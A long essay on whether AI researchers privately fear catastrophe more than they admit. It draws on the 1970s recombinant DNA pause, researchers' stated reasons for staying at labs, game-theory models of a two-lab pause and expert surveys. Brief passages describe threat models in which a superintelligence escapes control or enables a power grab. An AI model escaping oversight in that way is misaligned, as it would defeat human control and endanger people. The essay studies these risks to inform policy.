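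The concern reached a wider group in June 1973, at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to join DNA from different organisms. Later that day, two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, within about half an hour, the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the problem. In their letter to the Academy's president, Singer and Soll (1973) wrote that a majority had agreed some of the new molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. The participants also voted, by a smaller margin, to send the letter to the journal *Science*. Those in the room learned from the votes how many others were worried, and the rest of the field learned of the concern from the published letter.

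The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. He recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July they publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. Many scientists disagreed with the request, but Grace found that everyone complied.

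In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. The organisers stayed up on the last night drafting a statement. They planned to avoid a vote on it because they expected to lose. When participants pushed for a vote, only four or five people opposed the draft. The organisers were among the best-connected people in the field, but they had badly misjudged how their colleagues would vote.

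That looks like pluralistic ignorance, but the vote has other possible explanations. The statement ended the pause and let most work restart under safety rules, so people could support it because they wanted to get back to their experiments. Lawyers had also frightened the audience the evening before by talking about legal liability. Stanley Cohen, who voted against the statement, said that people who disagreed with the organisers were afraid to speak. If he was right, some of the apparent agreement was preference falsification in favour of caution.

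Both Grace and Yudkowsky can find support in this story. The pause came after a phone call, some private conversations and about three years of gradually larger meetings, and no single moment settled the matter. But the worry spread across the field through votes and published letters, which create common knowledge.

The molecular biologists' pause may also be a poor guide to what AI researchers can do. Their field was small, its leaders were among those worried, and the hazards came from experiments that people were about to run. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted about seven months. The astronomer Martin Rees, quoted in Grace's study, suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder today. The feared organisms never appeared, and scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have foreseen this.

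Such pauses are rare. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, no scientists in any discipline had ever before voluntarily stopped experiments in a new field. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists only six somewhat similar cases of private actors restraining a risky technology, including Asilomar and the physicists' secrecy. This might mean that growing concern seldom leads to a pause, or that few technologies have seemed dangerous enough to need one.

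### Is the usual process good enough?

One critic accepted Grace's claim that most dangers come without a fire alarm but argued that this is the problem. Systems that create common knowledge are expensive, so they don't exist unless somebody has paid for them, and people cope badly without them. The critic cited examples including the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and COVID-19, and questioned whether the pandemic would have become so bad if ordinary conversation were enough.

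COVID-19 supports both sides. According to UnHerd, a British magazine, a blogger named Jacob published a post called "Seeing the Smoke" in February 2020. He told readers who were reluctant to look silly that he would stand up first. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, later said that this post and another had helped him and others in the government realise they were "going terribly wrong". One person speaking up did help, as Grace would predict. But if Cummings's account is accurate, people at the centre of government needed a blog post to take the danger seriously, at a time when weeks of delay were harmful.

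The Challenger disaster is a weaker example because the engineers voiced their worry and managers failed to pass it on, whereas in pluralistic ignorance worried people hide their fear from one another. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets argued against the launch the night before, and their managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the engineers' opposition. Wider knowledge of it might therefore have stopped the launch.

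The two sides partly agree. Grace accepts that a built alarm could help, and she concedes that the usual process of escalation doesn't look obviously up to the challenge of AI. In a footnote she says she suspects coordinated action on AI will come too late. They disagree mainly about speed. Yudkowsky expects the evidence to stay arguable, and researchers to stay stuck, until AGI arrives, while Grace expects both the evidence and the conversation to keep developing. The joint statements that researchers issued in 2023 and 2026 are therefore relevant to the dispute.

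Yudkowsky and Grace also give worried people different advice. Yudkowsky wants them to act on the warning signs they can already see. Grace thinks the lack of an alarm is no reason to rush to act. She suggests that people ask whether they'd be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among their current associates, and adjust their beliefs to allow for that embarrassment.

### Making fear less embarrassing

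Grace offers sixteen ideas for helping people act on their own judgment in company. The main ones for a research field are:

- Worried people can voice their concerns openly, which makes it easier for the next person. Listeners can respond to concerns that sound wrong with curiosity instead of laughter.
- Organisers can have people discuss a danger in pairs or small groups before they face a full room.
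- Researchers can publish evidence that others can cite, such as surveys of expert opinion.
- Companies can appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, with the authority to halt a project on safety grounds. In one of the filmed experiments, people who had ignored the alarm left quickly when someone in a vest told them to.
- Institutions can write cautious policies well in advance, and have them written by people who won't be embarrassed by them.
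- Individuals can state ahead of time what would make them change course, so that they notice if their standards slip.
- Someone can build an alarm, by choosing measurable signs of danger and getting respected bodies to agree on what to do when they appear.

Small discussions and surveys would help most if researchers are wrong about what their colleagues think. A warden or an agreed policy could work even if everyone already knew what their colleagues thought, because it gives people a reason to stop that doesn't depend on how afraid they look.

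## The view that researchers know the danger and stay for other reasons

Talking more openly would change little if worried researchers already knew how worried their colleagues were and had decided to keep working anyway. They may well know. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, AI researchers gather around water coolers and compare their "p(doom)", a guess at how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The essay is in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

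### What the researchers say

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and published a long explanation of his decision. He put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future in the double digits of percent. He thought Anthropic might play an important part in this and that no company had an adequate plan to prevent it. He believed he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee. Pluralistic ignorance could distort his estimate of how worried his colleagues were, but it didn't stop him from stating his own fears publicly.

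His main argument is that if nobody careful builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, somebody else will. He sees this as the only good reason to try to build it now, because he doesn't think its medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger. Given that competition, he thinks a careful company at the frontier can do things outsiders can't, such as run safety experiments on the newest models and publish the results, set standards that rivals might copy, and tell governments what is coming. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he notes that one must also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

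Paul Christiano gave a similar reason for joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his appointment in September. He estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control within three years and didn't think the industry was on track to make the danger acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly.

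Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI scene in San Francisco, heard a wider range of reasons when she interviewed researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. The interviews were off the record and lasted about an hour each. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that it was not uncommon for lab researchers to see something like a 10% chance of AI killing everybody. When she asked what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades, most had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left.

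She also asked why they were building it. The more common answer was that success would be worth the risk because it would end disease, make goods very cheap and give people a life of leisure. Many also thought that somebody was bound to build superintelligence. They reasoned that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so a worried employee might as well stay, get rich and try to make the product safer.

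A researcher who stays because of competitors should want to stop if the competitors stopped, but one who thinks the benefits are worth the risk has no such reason to stop. A few influential people Sun met went further and didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge, though she thinks this view is rare.

Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and some were friends. Her interviews also can't show whether the researchers are as frank with one another, since someone who admits to fear off the record may still hide it from colleagues.

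Sean Goedecke describes a stronger version of the argument about competitors in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. On this view, the first lab to build a self-improving AI will pull so far ahead that it can stop everyone else by hacking rival labs or even striking their data centres. Anyone who believes this and expects to build a safe superintelligence has a reason to hurry. Goedecke uses "AI researcher" to mean anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone, so his account doesn't show how common the belief is across the field.

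### Would leaving help?

The competitor argument also applies to individual jobs. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* urges safety researchers to stay out of the leading labs. One reader replied that whoever took the job instead would probably be less skilled and less motivated to work on safety. The reader thought worried people should probably take even ordinary engineering jobs, because an engineer's warnings are harder to dismiss than a safety specialist's. 80,000 Hours also defended recommending some non-safety jobs at labs. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with its advice, but he thinks joining a lab to do legitimate safety work is reasonable.

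The post's author answered that the effects are different when people decide together. One resignation opens a vacancy, but if a whole community stopped recommending lab jobs, everyone in it would learn that its members considered the work harmful.

If an engineer's decision to stay or leave shifts the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it changes the expected number of deaths by 8,000 in a world of eight billion people. So the belief that one departure changes little can't justify staying by itself. The engineer would also need another belief, such as that staying lowers the risk.

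Safety researchers have the best grounds for that belief, since some of their experiments need the newest models. But *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that their work also makes the models easier to sell and helps labs recruit idealists. An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao writes that alignment work (research on making AI do what people intend) gets a huge boost inside the company if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. As a result, leogao says, people drift from the problem of aligning AGI toward aligning the current model.

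Carlsmith also said he planned to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for freedom, security and perhaps children. He acknowledged the conflict of interest and said he might give the shares up later. Another Anthropic employee thought that having a stable, high-status job and the views of friends biased them far more than shares did. Leogao guesses that many senior people at OpenAI no longer work mainly for money, and that some like writing code or want to achieve something great in machine learning.

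### The case that these reasons are too tidy

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that incentives are part of the explanation. An engineer may think everyone will probably die regardless of their own choices, and take the salary and status in the meantime. But *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that such explanations assume people calculate more than they do, and it offers several other explanations.

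On this view, one reason researchers stay is that the field has got used to extreme risk. Engineers generally design bridges so that the chance of a serious structural failure within fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, which is at least 10,000 times higher. He presented the remaining 75% to 90% as good news.

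The essay compares this to anaesthesia. In the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from it, and the rate stayed level for more than two decades, although doctors studied the problem extensively. Simple monitoring later helped cut deaths about a hundredfold. The anaesthetists knew the figures and had not misread one another, but they had all come to regard the death rate as normal.

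Yudkowsky and Soares see little grief or horror among researchers and, like Bensinger, suspect that many of them think of extinction too abstractly. They add that people who took the danger seriously in 2015 didn't start AI companies, so the people who did had found some way to reassure themselves.

Much of this is offered as guesswork about other people's minds, and it is hard to check. But the point about normal risk leaves room for a subtler kind of pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who hears a colleague calmly give a p(doom) of 15% learns the colleague's estimate and also gets the impression that colleagues find that risk tolerable. Each of them might privately find it intolerable but keep working because nobody else seems to. They would know one another's estimates but misjudge one another's willingness to stop, and a survey of probability estimates alone would not detect the mistake.

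### How a company can end up calmer than its critics

A company can take risks that nearly all its employees would reject. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a firm that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. A firm driven only by profit would gamble, because it would lose no more if the world ended than if it went bankrupt. The post discusses how a firm could make that choice even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

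Hiring can make the average risk estimate inside a company too low without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and people's estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%. If only those who put it below 5% are willing to take the job, the average estimate inside the company will be 2.5%.

In a reply to the post, leogao called this kind of selection "very real" at OpenAI, saying that people who fear extinction often refuse to join and that many who care a lot become stressed and leave. Leogao thought the vast majority of the staff don't see extinction as a serious possibility. A reader asked whether a taboo stopped people from discussing it. Leogao thought no taboo was needed to explain the lack of discussion, since for most people a job is just a job, and colleagues rarely settle deep disagreements.

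If so, a worried person at OpenAI who thinks most colleagues are calm is right, and many of those colleagues aren't staying despite knowing the danger, because they don't believe in it. But this is one employee's impression. Leogao has to judge colleagues' private views largely from how they talk and act, and pluralistic ignorance makes that kind of judgment unreliable.

The post also suggests that companies can discourage dissent without persuading anyone. If a company replaces each person who objects with someone who will comply, a person who objects alone achieves nothing, even when everyone would like to object. Leogao says OpenAI rarely fires people for objecting, and that they more often feel sidelined and leave.

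Dividing up information could have a similar effect. Suppose that recognising a danger requires three facts, and three teams that seldom talk each know a different one. All the employees could then be sensible and still not be alarmed. Leogao doubts that this explains much at OpenAI so far. Large companies do split into teams that don't talk, but leogao doesn't think missing information explains why some people are worried and others aren't.

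People can also commit themselves gradually. Sun told 80,000 Hours that some students at Berkeley had chosen dissertation topics to suit a lab. A student who does this may then take a job there and wait for the shares to vest. The employer may change in the meantime. Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI groups to do more commercial research, and OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, set up a company and partnered with Microsoft. Someone may therefore end up in a job they would have refused at the start, without ever feeling that it was time to say no.

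A firm rule set in advance might help, but such rules are hard to write. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, what capability would make him halt development if he ran an AI company. Speaking for himself, he said he couldn't draw such a line. He said he would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether governments or other companies would act in response or just laugh.

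### Two labs deciding whether to pause

Karnofsky's answer depends on what he expects others to do. In a hypothetical case, two labs must each decide whether to pause without seeing the other's choice. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for the lab making the decision, counting danger, profit and prestige together.

| | The other lab pauses | The other lab continues |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pauses | 4 | 0 |
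| This lab continues | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that continuing alone is worth 3 to a lab. The lab would rather join a pause (4) than continue while its rival pauses (3), but it would rather continue alongside its rival (2) than pause alone (0). This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if it is sure the other will.

How sure does it have to be? If the lab thinks its rival will pause with probability p, it expects 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from continuing. Pausing is better when

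4p > p + 2, or p > 2/3.

If two labs each give the other a 50% chance of pausing, both will continue, and each will get 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both paused. If each then learns that the other is just as worried and raises its estimate to 90%, pausing is worth 3.6 and continuing 2.9, so both pause without a treaty.

The discovery may have to be common knowledge, because each lab's choice depends on what it thinks the other expects.

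If continuing alone is worth 5, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing is better whether the rival pauses (5 against 4) or continues (2 against 0). If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is better only when 4p > 3p + 2, which is impossible because p would have to be greater than 2. Each lab would do better to continue even if it were certain that the other was terrified and about to stop.

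An enforceable agreement can change this by making it less profitable to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability d, early enough for the other to restart, so that both end up with 2. Cheating then pays

5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d,

which is less than 4 once d is above one third. Even then the labs only reach an assurance game, and each still has to trust that the other will join. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two countries, likewise finds that mutual racing remains a stable outcome. It adds that inspectors' work gets harder with time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner.

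Correcting what people believe about one another is only one way to make cooperation more likely. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used a table of the same form to study whether AI companies would invest properly in safety. They list five things that encourage cooperation: more trust that others will cooperate, a bigger reward when everyone does, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits it, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. Trust is p in the calculations above, and the other four are the numbers in the table. Ending pluralistic ignorance mainly raises p, so it helps only if the numbers in the table already make cooperating worthwhile at a higher p.

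### Which game is it?

Theorists disagree, largely because they include different things in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses. That conclusion is nearly built into the model, because its formula for security leaves out the danger of losing control of the AI.

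*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes that danger into account and reaches the opposite conclusion, that countries would prefer to stop together if they could trust each other. It argues that a superintelligence powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage is also powerful enough to provoke a pre-emptive attack, escape control or let a small group seize power at home.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that either side could be right. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be. If both countries think it would be fairly mild, both race. If both think it would be extremely bad, both pause without needing to trust each other. Between these extremes, both may want to pause but fear that the other would exploit it. Racing is most tempting when the two are almost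 level. In some other cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs under which two unsafe players do better than two safe ones when there is no risk of disaster. Safe play becomes better for both only when that risk can build up to more than about 13%. Below that level there is no dilemma, so people who put the risk that low might race contentedly and have nothing to hide from one another.

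Lab leaders' public statements don't show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, in which each lab would keep to a pause if the others did. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined. Amodei said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Transformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but labs prefer a joint pause to a joint race in both games. Telling the games apart would require knowing whether Hassabis would keep to a pause that he could safely break.

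The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was also ambiguous. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", which is a claim about p. If he is right, continuing is the better choice in either game. If he is wrong, continuing might be the result of a harmful misunderstanding.

Both games also rest on the assumption that every player would like a joint pause. Carlsmith points out that some companies seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. One such company could spoil an agreement among all the others. That may be why the lab employees who signed a July 2026 letter asked the US government to support international tools for pacing AI (Fortune, 2026) and didn't ask their own employers to slow down.

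### The bomb project after Germany dropped out

The argument that someone worse will build it first has had one real test. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War because they feared that Germany would get the bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Joseph Rotblat (1985) recalls that he then asked to leave Los Alamos and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He wondered why others who had joined for the same reason stayed.

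The explanation Rotblat heard most often was scientific curiosity. His colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait longer, because the bomb might end the war with Japan and save American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

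Rotblat's account contains nearly every explanation for the calm among AI researchers. The scientists who feared for their careers resemble the people in Granovetter's crowd who won't act first. The curious scientists committed themselves gradually, because they kept postponing the date when they would start objecting. Most of the scientists, however, weren't troubled.

Secrecy also hid why Rotblat left. The security service had compiled a file accusing him of spying. He easily showed that the accusation was false, but the service's chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Officially, he left because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Colleagues who shared his doubts therefore saw him leave for family reasons and learned nothing about how many others had doubts.

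Rotblat was writing forty years later, from conversations he had not collected systematically. He couldn't discuss his decision with anyone at the time, so he is a poor witness to how many people might have followed him. Still, many scientists had given the German threat as their main reason for working on the bomb, and when that threat disappeared they found other reasons. The new reasons may have been sincere, since the war with Japan was still going on. But the episode suggests that the German threat had mattered less to their decisions than people thought.

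### Telling a reason from a rationalisation

People rarely know all their own motives, so a researcher's honest account of why they stay can still be wrong. It is more useful to ask what each reason predicts. A researcher who stays only because rivals would build the technology anyway should want the rivals stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that researchers who blame China rarely even mention a treaty, and that nobody gave China as a reason when OpenAI began. The first complaint is fairly strong if true, but the second is weaker because a person may join for one reason and stay for another.

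Carlsmith does better by this standard, since he publicly supports coordinated limits on superintelligence. But when he published his explanation, he hadn't signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. He said that he was still thinking about its requirement of strong public support and that he might yet sign.

The argument for working at a careful lab is suspect because people at so many labs make it. One person replying to *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* found it worrying that staff at many AI companies think their own will use its power better than whichever company would replace it. Some may be right, but they can't all work for the most careful lab. The claim would be more convincing from a lab that had given up something commercially valuable for safety. Carlsmith himself distrusts stories in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling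 cost.

One could test whether safety researchers stay at a lab for the sake of their work by asking whether it needs the newest models, whether they publish the results, and whether they would do it outside a lab if given access to those models. Someone who would refuse to move even with that access and the same salary probably has other reasons for staying as well.

Money and company culture are harder to rule out by introspection. When one Anthropic employee said that equity hardly ever crossed their mind in internal debates, a critic replied that this is poor evidence, because people don't notice everything that sways them. Researchers who wrote down their views before joining a lab, as Carlsmith did, offer a better check. If their estimates of the danger consistently fell after they joined, while the estimates of similar people outside did not, the lab would be a likely cause. Comparing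 employees who have pledged their shares to charity with those who have kept them would be less informative, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

An anonymous survey could test several of these reasons by asking lab researchers whether they would stop if they were sure that rival labs would too, and to guess what share of their colleagues would say yes. Researchers who stay only because of the competition should say yes, while those who stay for the promised utopia, the puzzle or the pay have less reason to. If most said yes but guessed that few others would, that would be pluralistic ignorance, even if they all already knew each other's p(doom).

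## How worried AI researchers are

The explanations so far assume that many AI researchers are worried. Sceptics think most are not, and that the field's apparent calm is real. If the sceptics are right, there is little hidden worry to misread, and AI research fails the first part of the test for pluralistic ignorance.

### The sceptics' case

Few researchers bring up extinction when a survey lets them name any worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that University College London ran in the summer of 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, came up in 3.4% of the answers. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), lost jobs (7.1%) and hype (5.1%)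 were all more common.

Of the same researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology whose dangers come from how people use it.

Many researchers also seem to have given catastrophe little thought. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that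 AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

Most researchers carry on working as before, but this doesn't show that they are unworried. Sceptics can argue that someone who really believed their work had a 10% chance of killing everyone would surely do something about it. That argument takes calm behaviour at face value, which is the central mistake in pluralistic ignorance.

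### When a survey asks for a number

Researchers sound much more worried when asked for a probability in a survey. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six top AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people they reached (15%) responded.

Nearly all of them answered a question about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to divide 100% among five outcomes, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Most also got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

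| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

On the first question, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and on the other three, between 41% and 51% did, depending on the wording. The typical researcher therefore thinks catastrophe is unlikely, but a large share put the risk far higher than passengers would accept on a flight.

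About 68% of the survey's respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Asked what pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. More than half called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

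These answers were anonymous, so researchers who secretly wanted the field to slow down could say so without fearing their colleagues' reactions. Only about a third of respondents said they wanted this. That suggests that many who see a serious risk don't conclude from it what Yudkowsky or Bensinger would, even in private.

### How 3% and 40% can both be right

The two surveys' results are compatible because UCL asked which worry comes first, while AI Impacts, Grace's research group, asked how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity within the next century and be nearly certain that it will spread misinformation this year. If that researcher can name only one worry, it may well be misinformation. Many of Grace and colleagues' respondents must have held both views, because 86% of those who rated a list of dangers thought that false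 information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The UCL figure is also a low estimate of how many people put catastrophe first. The coders counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. All five categories add up to 12%, but that is too high because one answer could get up to three codes and some of the people who mentioned advanced AI didn't sound afraid of it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a commentary on the survey, likewise warns that the 3% is incomplete because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

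UCL would have counted some fears of mass death as malicious use. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders which risk worries them most, almost all name a deadly pathogen that someone makes with AI's help. A researcher who gave UCL that answer would probably not have counted towards the 3.4%.

Still, if the surveys describe roughly the same population, and about 40% of it gives extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance, then at most about one in twelve of those people call existential risk their greatest worry (3.4 ÷ 40). Even with the broader count, the share is under a third. Almost anyone who ranked worries by expected deaths would put a 10% chance of losing eight billion people first. Either researchers, like most people, don't rank their worries that way, or they take their 10% estimates less seriously than they seem to.

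The typical AI researcher may have mixed views. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, by Luye Bao and others, of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, and 21% were straightforwardly positive.

Field's respondents also had mixed views. Although 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, about 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These respondents may think the danger is real but smaller than the most vocal people claim. They may also see concern as part of a researcher's job, just as an engineer checks the bolts on a bridge they expect to stand, so the 78% figure is only weak evidence of fear.

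### Specialists and newer polls

People who study AI's risks give higher numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland questioned 272 specialists between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

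The panel estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of them, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). Assuming practical, affordable precautions, both estimates fell to about 12%.

These figures are not comparable with the estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. The panel also included policy advisers and governance specialists, and some members had nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The team warns that experts who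 volunteer may be more worried than the rest, and that each rated only risks in their own specialism, where their concern may be greatest. The study is therefore weak evidence of how worried ordinary machine-learning researchers are.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a more recent online survey, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Only 8% said it was not plausible at all. But nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while about 10% expected it to be extremely bad.

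Nearly 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) apparently describes the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development. That share is well above the 35% who preferred a slower pace in 2023, but the questions and samples differed, and with 103 people, chance alone could move such a figure by about ten percentage points either way.

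Opinion about timing has changed. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the Cybernews poll, which used a less demanding definition of AGI, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years.

Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the share of researchers giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, even though the forecast date moved 13 years closer. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote about its methods in October 2025. The best evidence about the whole field is therefore three years old, and the newer evidence comes from a small poll.

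### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is.

Grace replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and payment gave people without strong views a reason to respond. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because a question about extinction annoyed them. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including that of Yudkowsky's institute, and saw no clear effect on the response rate.

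She accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part. But only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and she treats that figure as a rough ceiling on the safety community's share. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, and so are unlikely to have taken the survey because of the danger. Their median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

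A rough calculation shows how much bias it would take to change the picture. Suppose a share x of the field gives an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and these people are twice as likely to respond as everyone else. Their share of the responses is then

2x ÷ (2x + 1 − x) = 2x ÷ (1 + x).

If researchers who give these odds were twice as likely to respond as others, the observed 38% would imply a true share of about 23%. If they were three times as likely, the true share would still be about 17%, or one researcher in six. Bias that large would be surprising after Grace's checks.

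The UCL survey has a bigger problem with non-response. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis. They give the response rate as 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%, which is fairer to compare with AI Impacts' 15% because nearly everyone who started that survey finished it. UCL offered no payment, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the 3.4%, since people who care about bias or privacy might have been just as keen to respond as people who fear extinction.

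### Whether a number is a belief

O'Donovan and colleagues mainly object to how the AI Impacts survey frames its questions. They argue that asking researchers to predict extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and varied their views are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the danger differently. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. Researchers who would never have raised extinction themselves can hardly avoid it when asked for its probability.

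Grace answers that even rough guesses are enough to refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She also points out that half of respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. The framing of UCL's question also affects its results, because respondents could choose only one worry and the survey didn't record any others.

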